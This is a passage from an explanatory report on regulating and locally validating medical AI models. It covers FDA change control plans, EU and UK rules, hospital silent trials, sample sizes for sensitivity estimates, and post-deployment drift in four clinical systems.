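A 510(k) summary must explain why the FDA found the product equivalent to its predicate, including the test results if the decision relied on them. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. Instead of a summary, they may file a statement and supply the information to anyone who asks. The rule doesn't specifically require results for each scanner or the names of the test hospitals.

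Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer would give the FDA the names of the hospitals that supplied data. The product's labelling, which includes the user instructions, would describe performance across sites and equipment at each threshold the hospital can choose, as well as known limitations. A hospital could then see whether the test had included its type of machine. It would still have to ask the manufacturer for other figures that help with local use, such as the distribution of scores on source patients.

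### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared product normally has to apply to the FDA again. In December 2022, Congress added an exception, section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* is the August 2025 version of the FDA's final guidance on writing a plan for AI products. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding.

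A plan has three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

In the FDA's example, the feeding tube manufacturer's plan is to raise sensitivity by retraining on new data and to make the software work with more X-ray machines. Sensitivity reaches the target, and performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones, so the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA again. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train a detector for collapsed lungs. The detector is just as accurate, but it needs a new application because it was not in the plan.

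The FDA wants each update compared with both the original product and the latest version. Suppose the plan lets sensitivity fall by up to two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous one, five updates that each lost two points could take sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because sensitivity would already have fallen by four points.

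If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA generally treats the product as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell across state lines.

### A model that adapts at each hospital

A plan can also cover changes that differ from one hospital to another. The FDA asks the manufacturer to say which local conditions justify a change, how often changes will happen, and whether people or the software will make them. The agency is willing to consider automatic changes but recommends limiting their extent.

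In one of its examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for a group of patients on whom it previously had too little data. The manufacturer tests the model against patient outcomes and installs it only at the hospitals concerned. The plan allows this. In a second version of the example, the manufacturer makes the same change but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the plan, so it has to apply again.

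Here is how the FDA's criteria would probably apply to the repairs described in earlier sections:

| Change at one hospital | Could a plan cover it? | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for each machine | probably, within a stated range | sensitivity and false alarms in labelled local patients who were not used to choose the threshold |
| Scores rescaled for local prevalence | probably, within a stated range | calibration on labelled local patients |
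| New scanner or scanner software | yes, the FDA lists this kind of change | performance equivalent to that on the existing machines |
| Retraining on labelled local patients | yes, as in the ventilator example | comparison with the original and latest versions on other local patients |
| Retraining on unlabelled images, as with SHOT | perhaps, if the plan fixes the method and its settings | the same comparison, which requires labels |
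| Updating after every batch, as with Tent | difficult | trials of the whole procedure at many hospitals, then limits and regular labelled checks |
| Detecting another disease | no | new application |

The manufacturer would still need labelled patient data to show that the model meets the plan's criteria after source-free adaptation. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, describes suitable criteria as quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. An increase in the model's confidence would not meet that description.

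Testing at every hospital could be expensive. Suppose the skin-cancer model has a true sensitivity of 90% at hospital B, and the plan requires evidence that it is above 85%. For an 80% chance of passing a standard one-sided test, B needs about 280 patients with melanoma. Since 2% of its patients have melanoma, it would have to test about 14,000 patients. A manufacturer could test fewer patients at each hospital by pooling data from similar hospitals, but it would then have to assume that they are similar.

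Tent raises further difficulties because it changes the model with every batch. A plan could include a guardrail, such as a rule that restores the original model if the share of patients flagged by the adapted model leaves a set range. This rule would have detected the collapse at hospital 5 in the tumour detection experiment, but the original model it restored would still have missed most of the tumours there.

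The FDA also expects the labelling to describe the current version, including any site-specific changes. That is manageable for a model that changes once a year, but it's hard to see how a manufacturer could do it for one that changes several times a day.

Plans belong to manufacturers, so they would not cover a hospital that adapted a product by itself. A plan also can't ensure that the manufacturer hears about a change in the hospital's equipment. If the upgrade in Grampian had happened in the United States, a plan could have allowed new thresholds for the new scanner software, but someone would first have had to notice that the AI's recall rate had jumped.

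A plan accepted in one country may not be accepted in another, and IMDRF notes that some regulators may not accept such plans at all. A manufacturer could then have a repaired model in American hospitals while hospitals elsewhere wait for permission to use it.

### Drafts, questions and a contract

The draft lifecycle guidance would fill some of these gaps. MedTech Dive reports that it recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale, because changes in patients or disease patterns can make a model less accurate. But the guidance was still a draft in July 2026, marked "not for implementation".

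The FDA had put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The B-list is for documents that the agency will publish as resources permit, according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* (2025). The agency generally aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, and on all of them within five. Final guidance on real-world evidence and on change control plans had higher priority, according to MedTech Dive.

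Developers can easily mistake the FDA's draft guidance for final guidance. *AI as health care*, by Scott, Prebula and Kontos, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, describes it as new guidance under which the FDA increasingly expects developers to monitor for drift, without mentioning that it is a draft.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI products perform in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many products are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The agency asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, where their data come from, and what prompts them to investigate. It was especially interested in methods already in wide use. Covington, a law firm, notes that most of the FDA's earlier guidance on real-world evidence dealt with one-time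 studies, whereas this request is about continuous monitoring.

The request did not propose a policy. Its examples of ways to identify drift include detecting changes in a model's inputs and outputs, which can reveal a shift but can't measure accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires diagnoses to compare with the model's outputs, and deciding who will supply them is harder than detecting a shift.

Under a contract announced on 18 November 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, will help the FDA develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said ECRI was looking for American hospitals to take part and wanted to measure performance over time in the places where clinicians use the devices. He gave no timetable, contract value or list of hospitals.

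ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has started to receive reports, but a fault is reported only if someone notices it.

### What the count of 1,357 devices shows

By 5 December 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of them:

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
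| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Assessed on patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

These figures don't show how many devices lose accuracy at a new hospital. A manufacturer can test a product on stored images from ten hospitals without registering a prospective trial, and a trial at only one hospital would provide little evidence about how a device performs elsewhere. Some devices may not need a trial of patient outcomes. For software that only reorders a radiologist's queue, the time saved may be a more sensible measure.

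The count does show that hospitals can rarely consult a prospective study of a product before buying it. Prospective studies help detect shift because they use current machines and patients. For example, only the silent trial in London revealed that Google's mammography system would recall far too many women at its old thresholds. If few products go through a prospective trial, hospitals will discover more of these problems after buying the products.

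Lunde also found that 62% of the studies were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients. Lunde blames this on financial incentives, the reliance on predicates and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. This also affects other countries, because they often treat FDA clearance as a reason to admit a product, sometimes without testing it on their own patients.

### The European Union

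The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Most diagnostic software falls into class IIa or higher, so a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess it before the manufacturer can add the CE mark and sell it. Products with certificates under the older rules may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if the manufacturer meets certain conditions.

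The manufacturer must carry out a *clinical evaluation*. For diagnostic software, this means showing that the output is related to the disease, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it gives useful results in the intended patients. The evidence can come from the manufacturer's own studies, from published research or from an equivalent device. Unlike a 510(k) application, the evaluation must show that the clinical evidence is sufficient for the product itself, even when some of it comes from another device.

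After a product goes on sale, its manufacturer must collect data on its use, update the evaluation and write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for higher classes. The regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest risk class. Most imaging AI is in neither group, so a European hospital may find less public information about a product than an American hospital would.

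The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that needs a notified body. Several of them concern distribution shift directly:

- Training and test data must be sufficiently representative, and must take account of the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used.
- The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and its instructions must state the accuracy.
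- If a system keeps learning after sale, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels carries a very similar risk.
- The supplier must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and users such as hospitals must monitor how it operates.

The act also has a version of the change control plan. Changes to a learning system don't require a new assessment if the supplier specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

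None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The act adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main safeguard. It requires manufacturers to monitor their products, but it doesn't set a minimum number of hospitals or scanners for an imaging AI or require a test at each hospital that buys one.

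### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain has its own rules but still accepts many products with a CE mark. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers selling there have had to monitor their products more strictly. They must plan how to collect data on each product, look for trends in incidents, and usually report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30.

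These rules would work best for sudden and visible failures, such as the jump in recalls in Grampian. If an upgrade lowered the scores instead, the 15 days would start only once the manufacturer knew of a possible link between a missed cancer and its product.

The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026. The changes introduce conditional authorisation and duties to monitor products once they are on the market. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

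### Lighter entry and stronger monitoring

In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Generative AI can take open-ended questions and give a different answer each time. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the possible forms of monitoring include repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for drift. The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA's paper is not binding and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

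The argument for such a trade also applies to ordinary image classifiers. No test before sale can cover every hospital or a scanner upgrade that hasn't happened yet. A longer trial of Mia before the upgrade would not have shown how the new software changed Mia's scores. Real use produces far more data than any trial, and the data come from the hospitals where the product is used. Delay also leaves patients without a useful product, or without an update that would repair a faulty one.

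The main argument against it is that patients are harmed by the errors until monitoring finds them. Suppose 100 hospitals use a product, and each tests 1,000 patients a month, of whom 2% are ill. If the product's sensitivity is 80% instead of the expected 90%, it misses 200 more cases a month than expected, or 1,200 if the problem takes six months to find.

Monitoring is also hard to carry out, because it requires diagnoses, staff to collect them, and someone with the power to withdraw the product. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is still asking how to divide these responsibilities among manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals. The agency's broader advice on monitoring AI consists of a draft and a set of questions, whereas the law already requires manufacturers to show equivalence before sale. If the agency relaxed that requirement now, it would replace a binding check with a system that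 is still being designed. Lunde's figures add to this concern, since so few products have prospective evidence even under the present rules.

Testing before sale and monitoring afterward also find different faults. Testing at several outside hospitals can expose a shortcut like the pneumonia detector's, and there is little reason to wait until the product is used on patients to find it. A product that passes still needs monitoring to catch problems caused by later changes.

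A trade is easier to defend when the right answer is known quickly and mistakes do little lasting harm. The feeding tube software is a good candidate because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, so the hospital learns within hours or days whether the software was right and can switch it off if it does badly. The trade is harder to defend in breast screening, especially if the AI replaces a human reader, because it can take three years to find out which women the AI wrongly cleared.

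## How hospitals test a model before and after it goes live

A hospital can't tell from a regulator's approval how well a model will work on its own patients, so it has to test the model itself or find someone to do it. It can start with stored records, then run the model on current patients without showing the output to the staff treating them, and keep checking the model once staff have started to use it.

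### The steps of a local test

The order of the steps matters because a hospital that chooses its test patients or pass mark after seeing the scores can make almost any model look acceptable.

1. Decide what the model is for: which patients it will score, when, and what staff will do after an alert. Write down the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the highest acceptable number of false alarms.
2. Take recent patients in the order they arrived, including those with blurred scans or incomplete records. People who pick cases by hand tend to pick clear ones.
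3. Find out what was actually wrong with each patient. Whoever decides this should not see the model's output. Patients whom doctors sent home need follow-up, because some may have been ill.
4. Run the unchanged model and compare its outputs with the diagnoses, first for everyone and then for each scanner, department and patient group.
5. Set the threshold on some of these patients and test it on the others, as de Vries and colleagues did in Grampian.
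6. Run a silent trial on new patients.
7. Agree who may switch the model off, what evidence they need, and how staff will work without it.

The silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in stored records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the model to use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for treating a heart rhythm disorder, recommends checking calibration, subgroups, delays and missing inputs at this stage, and counting how often the model is run on patients of a kind it doesn't support.

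Hospitals have to work out most of the details of silent trials themselves. No formal guidelines for these trials exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group, Project CANAIRI, is developing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

The last step is easy to neglect. If only a committee that meets every three months can suspend a product, a jump in recalls like Grampian's could affect hundreds of healthy women before the next meeting.

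### A silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto evaluates AI models in three stages: development, a silent trial, and a clinical evaluation in which staff see the output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one model's silent trial.

The model was meant to predict from ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery for an obstruction. Others recover without surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may also order an invasive test that uses a radioactive tracer.

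| Test | Kidney scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | about 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans in the original image format | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model predicted surgery for every kidney. The team suspected three causes: the children were younger than those in the original data, the balance of left and right kidneys was different, and the images had changed. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.51.

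The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the same preparation as the old ones didn't help until the team also saved them as JPEGs and reopened them. That raised the AUROC to 0.85 without retraining. SickKids had built this model itself, so a model can fail even at the hospital that developed it. Testing on the stored JPEGs could not have revealed this fault.

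The clinicians had asked for a threshold with 90% sensitivity, because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful. In the second trial the sensitivity was 97%, so a somewhat higher threshold would probably still have met the target and raised fewer false alarms.

Kwong and colleagues also checked the results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that included an obstructed kidney, which they take as support for the model's safety. But some groups were tiny, such as the girls in the second trial, who had only six scans of obstructed kidneys. The model flagged all six, but its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as 54%. The results are even less certain because the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from just 28 children.

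### How many labelled patients a test needs

To estimate sensitivity, a hospital needs enough patients who are ill. The usual formula for the number is

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points,

n = 3.84 · 0.9 · 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 ill patients

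The number of patients the hospital must include in the test depends on how common the disease is:

| Test population | Share who are ill | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, for sepsis | 7% | about 2,000 |
| Moles at hospital B, for melanoma | 2% | about 7,000 |
| Breast screening, for cancer | 0.8% | over 17,000 |

A margin of error of 10 points requires only 35 ill patients, but a margin of 2.5 points requires more than 550. If the true sensitivity is nearer 80%, a 5-point margin requires about 246. The hospital needs that many ill patients for each group it wants to assess separately, so assessing three types of scanner requires three times as many.

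The hospital can save some work by checking every flagged patient but only a sample of the others. Suppose a sepsis model flags 300 of 2,000 admissions, and 126 of the 300 have sepsis. Staff then check a random quarter of the 1,700 unflagged patients, or 425 records, which brings the total to 725 records instead of 2,000. If they find three cases of sepsis in the sample, they can estimate that the model missed about 12 in total, which gives a sensitivity of 126 out of 138, or about 91%.

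But this estimate depends on a few patients. If the sample had happened to include one missed case, the estimate would be 97%, and with six it would be 84%. Checking a larger share of the unflagged patients is the only way to make it more reliable.

Sometimes the records contain no usable label and clinicians have to supply one. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes such an audit at Stanford. It compared two models that could be used to identify patients who should discuss their future care, one from Epic and one of Stanford's own. The auditors calculated how many patients they needed and asked clinicians to label them. In all three settings, at least 76% of each model's alerts were correct, but Epic's model tended to have lower sensitivity for Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other", which the overall figures would not have shown.

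### What small hospitals can do

Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026). Many of these small hospitals could not collect data on 139 ill patients for each model in a reasonable time, and may have nobody to analyse the results.

A much smaller test can still catch a gross failure. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 20 ill patients and rejects it if it finds 14 or fewer of them. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail only about 1% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 50% would fail 98% of the time. A model with a sensitivity of 80% would usually pass, so the test can't reliably detect a moderate loss. At SickKids, ten children without an obstruction would have been enough to show that the model was flagging everyone.

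Small hospitals can also ask suppliers to do more. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to request validation data, known failure modes and any limits on which patients a product works for. A hospital could make the purchase conditional on a test with its own patients.

Hospitals that use the same scanner and treat similar patients could also test a model together, even if they aren't allowed to combine their records. In *federated evaluation*, every hospital runs the same fixed model on its own labelled patients and sends a coordinator only the counts of correct and incorrect results. Nobody trains the model, so there are no weight updates that could leak patient data. To calculate the AUROC and check calibration, the coordinator also needs the number of ill and healthy patients in each range of scores.

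Here is an invented example with five hospitals:

| Hospital | Ill patients | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 27 | 96% |
| 2 | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| 3 | 28 | 27 | 96% |
| 4 | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| 5 | 28 | 20 | 71% |
| All | 140 | 126 | 90% |

Together they have enough ill patients for the 5-point margin, though no single hospital does. But the combined sensitivity of 90% would mislead hospital 5, where the true sensitivity is probably between 51% and 87%. The coordinator should report each hospital's result as well as the total, and hospital 5 should investigate before it uses the model. As in federated training, the hospitals also have to agree on a definition of the disease.

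### How many hospitals test their models

McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025) describes an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals may skip local evaluation because of the cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it.

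Testing seems to have become more common since then. In the 2024 round of the survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. For bias, the figure rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 82% said they had checked at least some models for accuracy and 74% said the same for bias, while 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

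These figures probably overstate how much testing each hospital does. Hospitals reported on themselves, and about half of those invited did not respond. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also reports that the survey asked about data from "their hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model on patients in another city. A hospital could also answer yes whether the test included 20 patients or 20,000.

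Hospitals now have more AI to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of American hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images.

### What the accreditor recommends

The Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises hospitals to find out whether a tool has been tested on the populations they serve, and to make sure someone tunes or tests it on local data. It also advises them to ask, before buying, whether the supplier is willing to help with this.

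After a model goes live, a named person or group should be responsible for monitoring it. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools for paperwork. Suppliers should tell hospitals about updates so that staff can repeat the test when necessary. The supplier or another outside organisation can do the monitoring, which helps small hospitals but means that some suppliers check their own products.

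CHAI's own list of steps for introducing a model goes further by including a silent evaluation before use, according to a summary by CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State.

The guidance is voluntary. Palmieri and colleagues note that the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. They still expect it to matter in court, because judges may use respected guidance to decide whether a hospital took reasonable care. A small hospital that can't afford to comply could be in a difficult position, although courts may take its resources into account.

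In June 2026, the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary AI certificate for healthcare organisations. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn one. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. So patients can't use it to tell how well a particular model did in a local test.

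### Four models after they went live in Russia

A model that passes every validation step can still get worse afterwards. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

System A predicted transfers to intensive care and System B predicted sepsis. System C helped specialists diagnose patients in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MRI scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC and the *calibration slope*, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones.

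| | AUROC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| System C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| System D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, Systems A and B ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates were already off. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed little. System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, both the largest drops of the four systems, but its slope changed least.

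To see what a poor slope does to individual patients, we also need the *calibration intercept*, which should be 0 and is negative when the scores are too high overall. System A's later intercept was −0.36. If this and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted line, then

log-odds of the true risk = −0.36 + 0.71 × log-odds of the score

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A patient with a score of 80% would have a true risk of about 65%, and one with a score of 10% would have a true risk of about 13%. If staff acted on every score above 70%, many of the patients they responded to would have a true risk below 70%.

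### Missing and late data as an early warning

Kopanitsa also recorded how often the models' inputs were missing or late. In Systems A and B, missing data increased most for inputs that depend on timing, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the model ran. For example, a sepsis model that runs before the lactate result arrives estimates the risk without it.

Of all the factors studied, missing inputs were most strongly associated with a worsening slope in Systems A, B and C. In System D, changes in which inputs were available at all had the strongest association. Changes in patient demographics had little association with the slope in any system.

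A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but diagnoses took one to three days to arrive for System A, three to 14 days for System B, up to a month for System D and up to eight weeks for System C. Kopanitsa therefore recommends monitoring the data first. If more inputs are missing or late, the hospital should investigate, and it can correct the data, adjust the threshold or suspend the model before the diagnoses arrive. It then uses the diagnoses to check whether its response was right.

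This seems sensible, and checking for missing data takes little work. But the study doesn't show how well such an alarm would work. Missing inputs rose either before the slope fell or at the same time, and only the first case gives any warning. With one value a month, the analysis of each system had at most 24 data points. Kopanitsa did not test a specific alarm level, so a hospital can't tell how often to expect false alarms.

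The results also call for caution because the study has one author and covers one organisation. The systems are unnamed and the data are restricted, so outsiders can't easily check the results or find out whether their own product is among those studied. Kopanitsa excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or given new thresholds, so the results for the remaining four describe models that nobody maintained.

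Part of the early decline may not be drift. The pre-deployment figures came from internal or temporal validation, which can overestimate performance, so the model may have performed below those figures from the first day of real use. That overestimate can't explain the further decline after six months.

The models may also have changed the outcomes they were predicting. If System A's alerts led doctors to treat patients earlier, some patients would have avoided intensive care, and their high scores would have looked wrong. Kopanitsa mentions this problem but does not correct for it. This effect is probably not the main explanation for System A's results, since the share of cases transferred to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

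### Whether recurring local tests should replace external validation

In 2023, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Kopanitsa's results support part of that argument. If a model gets worse within months at the hospital where it is in use, a successful test elsewhere several years ago is weak evidence that it works today. Kopanitsa describes validation as a snapshot that depends on the workflow and data systems in place at the time.

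A local test also covers the hospital's scanners and image handling, not only the model. The fault at SickKids was in how the hospital saved its images, and no test at another hospital would have found it. A test elsewhere would also have missed the effect of the scanner upgrade in Grampian.

Palmieri and colleagues doubt that thousands of hospitals should each do the same testing, and think a rational system would do much of it once, centrally and with authority. They point out that hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch because they can rely on a state licence. Without something similar for AI, rich hospitals will test their models well while poor ones will trust the supplier.

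The comparison with doctors is limited because a licensed radiologist who moves to a hospital with a different scanner will usually notice that the images look different and adjust, whereas Mia did not adjust after the upgrade in Grampian. A central test can show that a model works well on the machines in the test, but not that a particular hospital's machine still produces the same kind of image.

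It is also unclear who would run the central tests. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that a private coalition with many industry members could act as an unofficial regulator and protect the dominant suppliers. The FDA could do more itself, but it would need a much larger budget.

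Much of the disagreement over recurring local validation stems from differences in how common the disease is. A large hospital can retest a sepsis model every year, because the test needs only about 2,000 admissions and software can label the cases. A breast screening service that sees 6,000 women a year would need almost three years to estimate a model's sensitivity once, and the scanner software might have changed again by then. Recurring local validation of sensitivity is therefore often impossible at a single site when the disease is rare.

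External validation also exposes shortcuts like the pneumonia detector's, which local tests are bad at detecting. If every hospital had to find these shortcuts itself, many would buy a faulty model first, and those with few cases might never discover the problem.

Dividing the work therefore seems better than replacing one kind of test with the other. A central laboratory or a group of hospitals could measure sensitivity on large numbers of patients, separately for each type of scanner. Each hospital would then check that its own data reach the model correctly, that the threshold produces a manageable number of alerts, and that the model finds most of a small set of known cases. It would repeat these checks after any update to the model or equipment and whenever inputs start to go missing. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reports that most published frameworks recommend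 evaluation, some before use and others throughout it. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is still little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models.

### Whether testing delays useful tools

Testing a model before it goes live delays the benefit to patients if the model works. Suppose a good model would help ten patients a month, a faulty one would harm ten a month, and a three-month silent trial always detects a fault. The trial would deprive 30 patients of help if the model is good, and would protect 120 from harm if the model is faulty and nobody would otherwise notice for a year.

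On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20%, since 0.2 × 120 = 0.8 × 30. If staff would notice a fault within a month without the trial, the trial protects only ten patients, and the chance of a fault must be above 75%. Testing before use is therefore most valuable when errors are hard to notice. For comparison, about a quarter of the radiology algorithms in Yu, Mohajer and Eng's review did much worse on outside data, though not every such drop in performance would harm patients.

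Testing can also delay a model's use less than expected, because a hospital can run the model on stored records while negotiating the contract and run the silent trial while training staff. Some faults appear almost immediately, as the excess recalls did in the London silent trial of Google's mammography system. The first trial at SickKids took five months, but the children lost nothing by the wait because the model predicted surgery for everyone and so could not have helped them.

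The objection is more serious in breast screening, because a service that waited three years for complete labels after each upgrade might never use the AI. It could instead check the AI's recall rate and test it on a set of known cancers, then introduce it while two people continue to read every mammogram. The AI would save no reading time at first, but women would not depend on it to find their cancers while the service collected the missing diagnoses.
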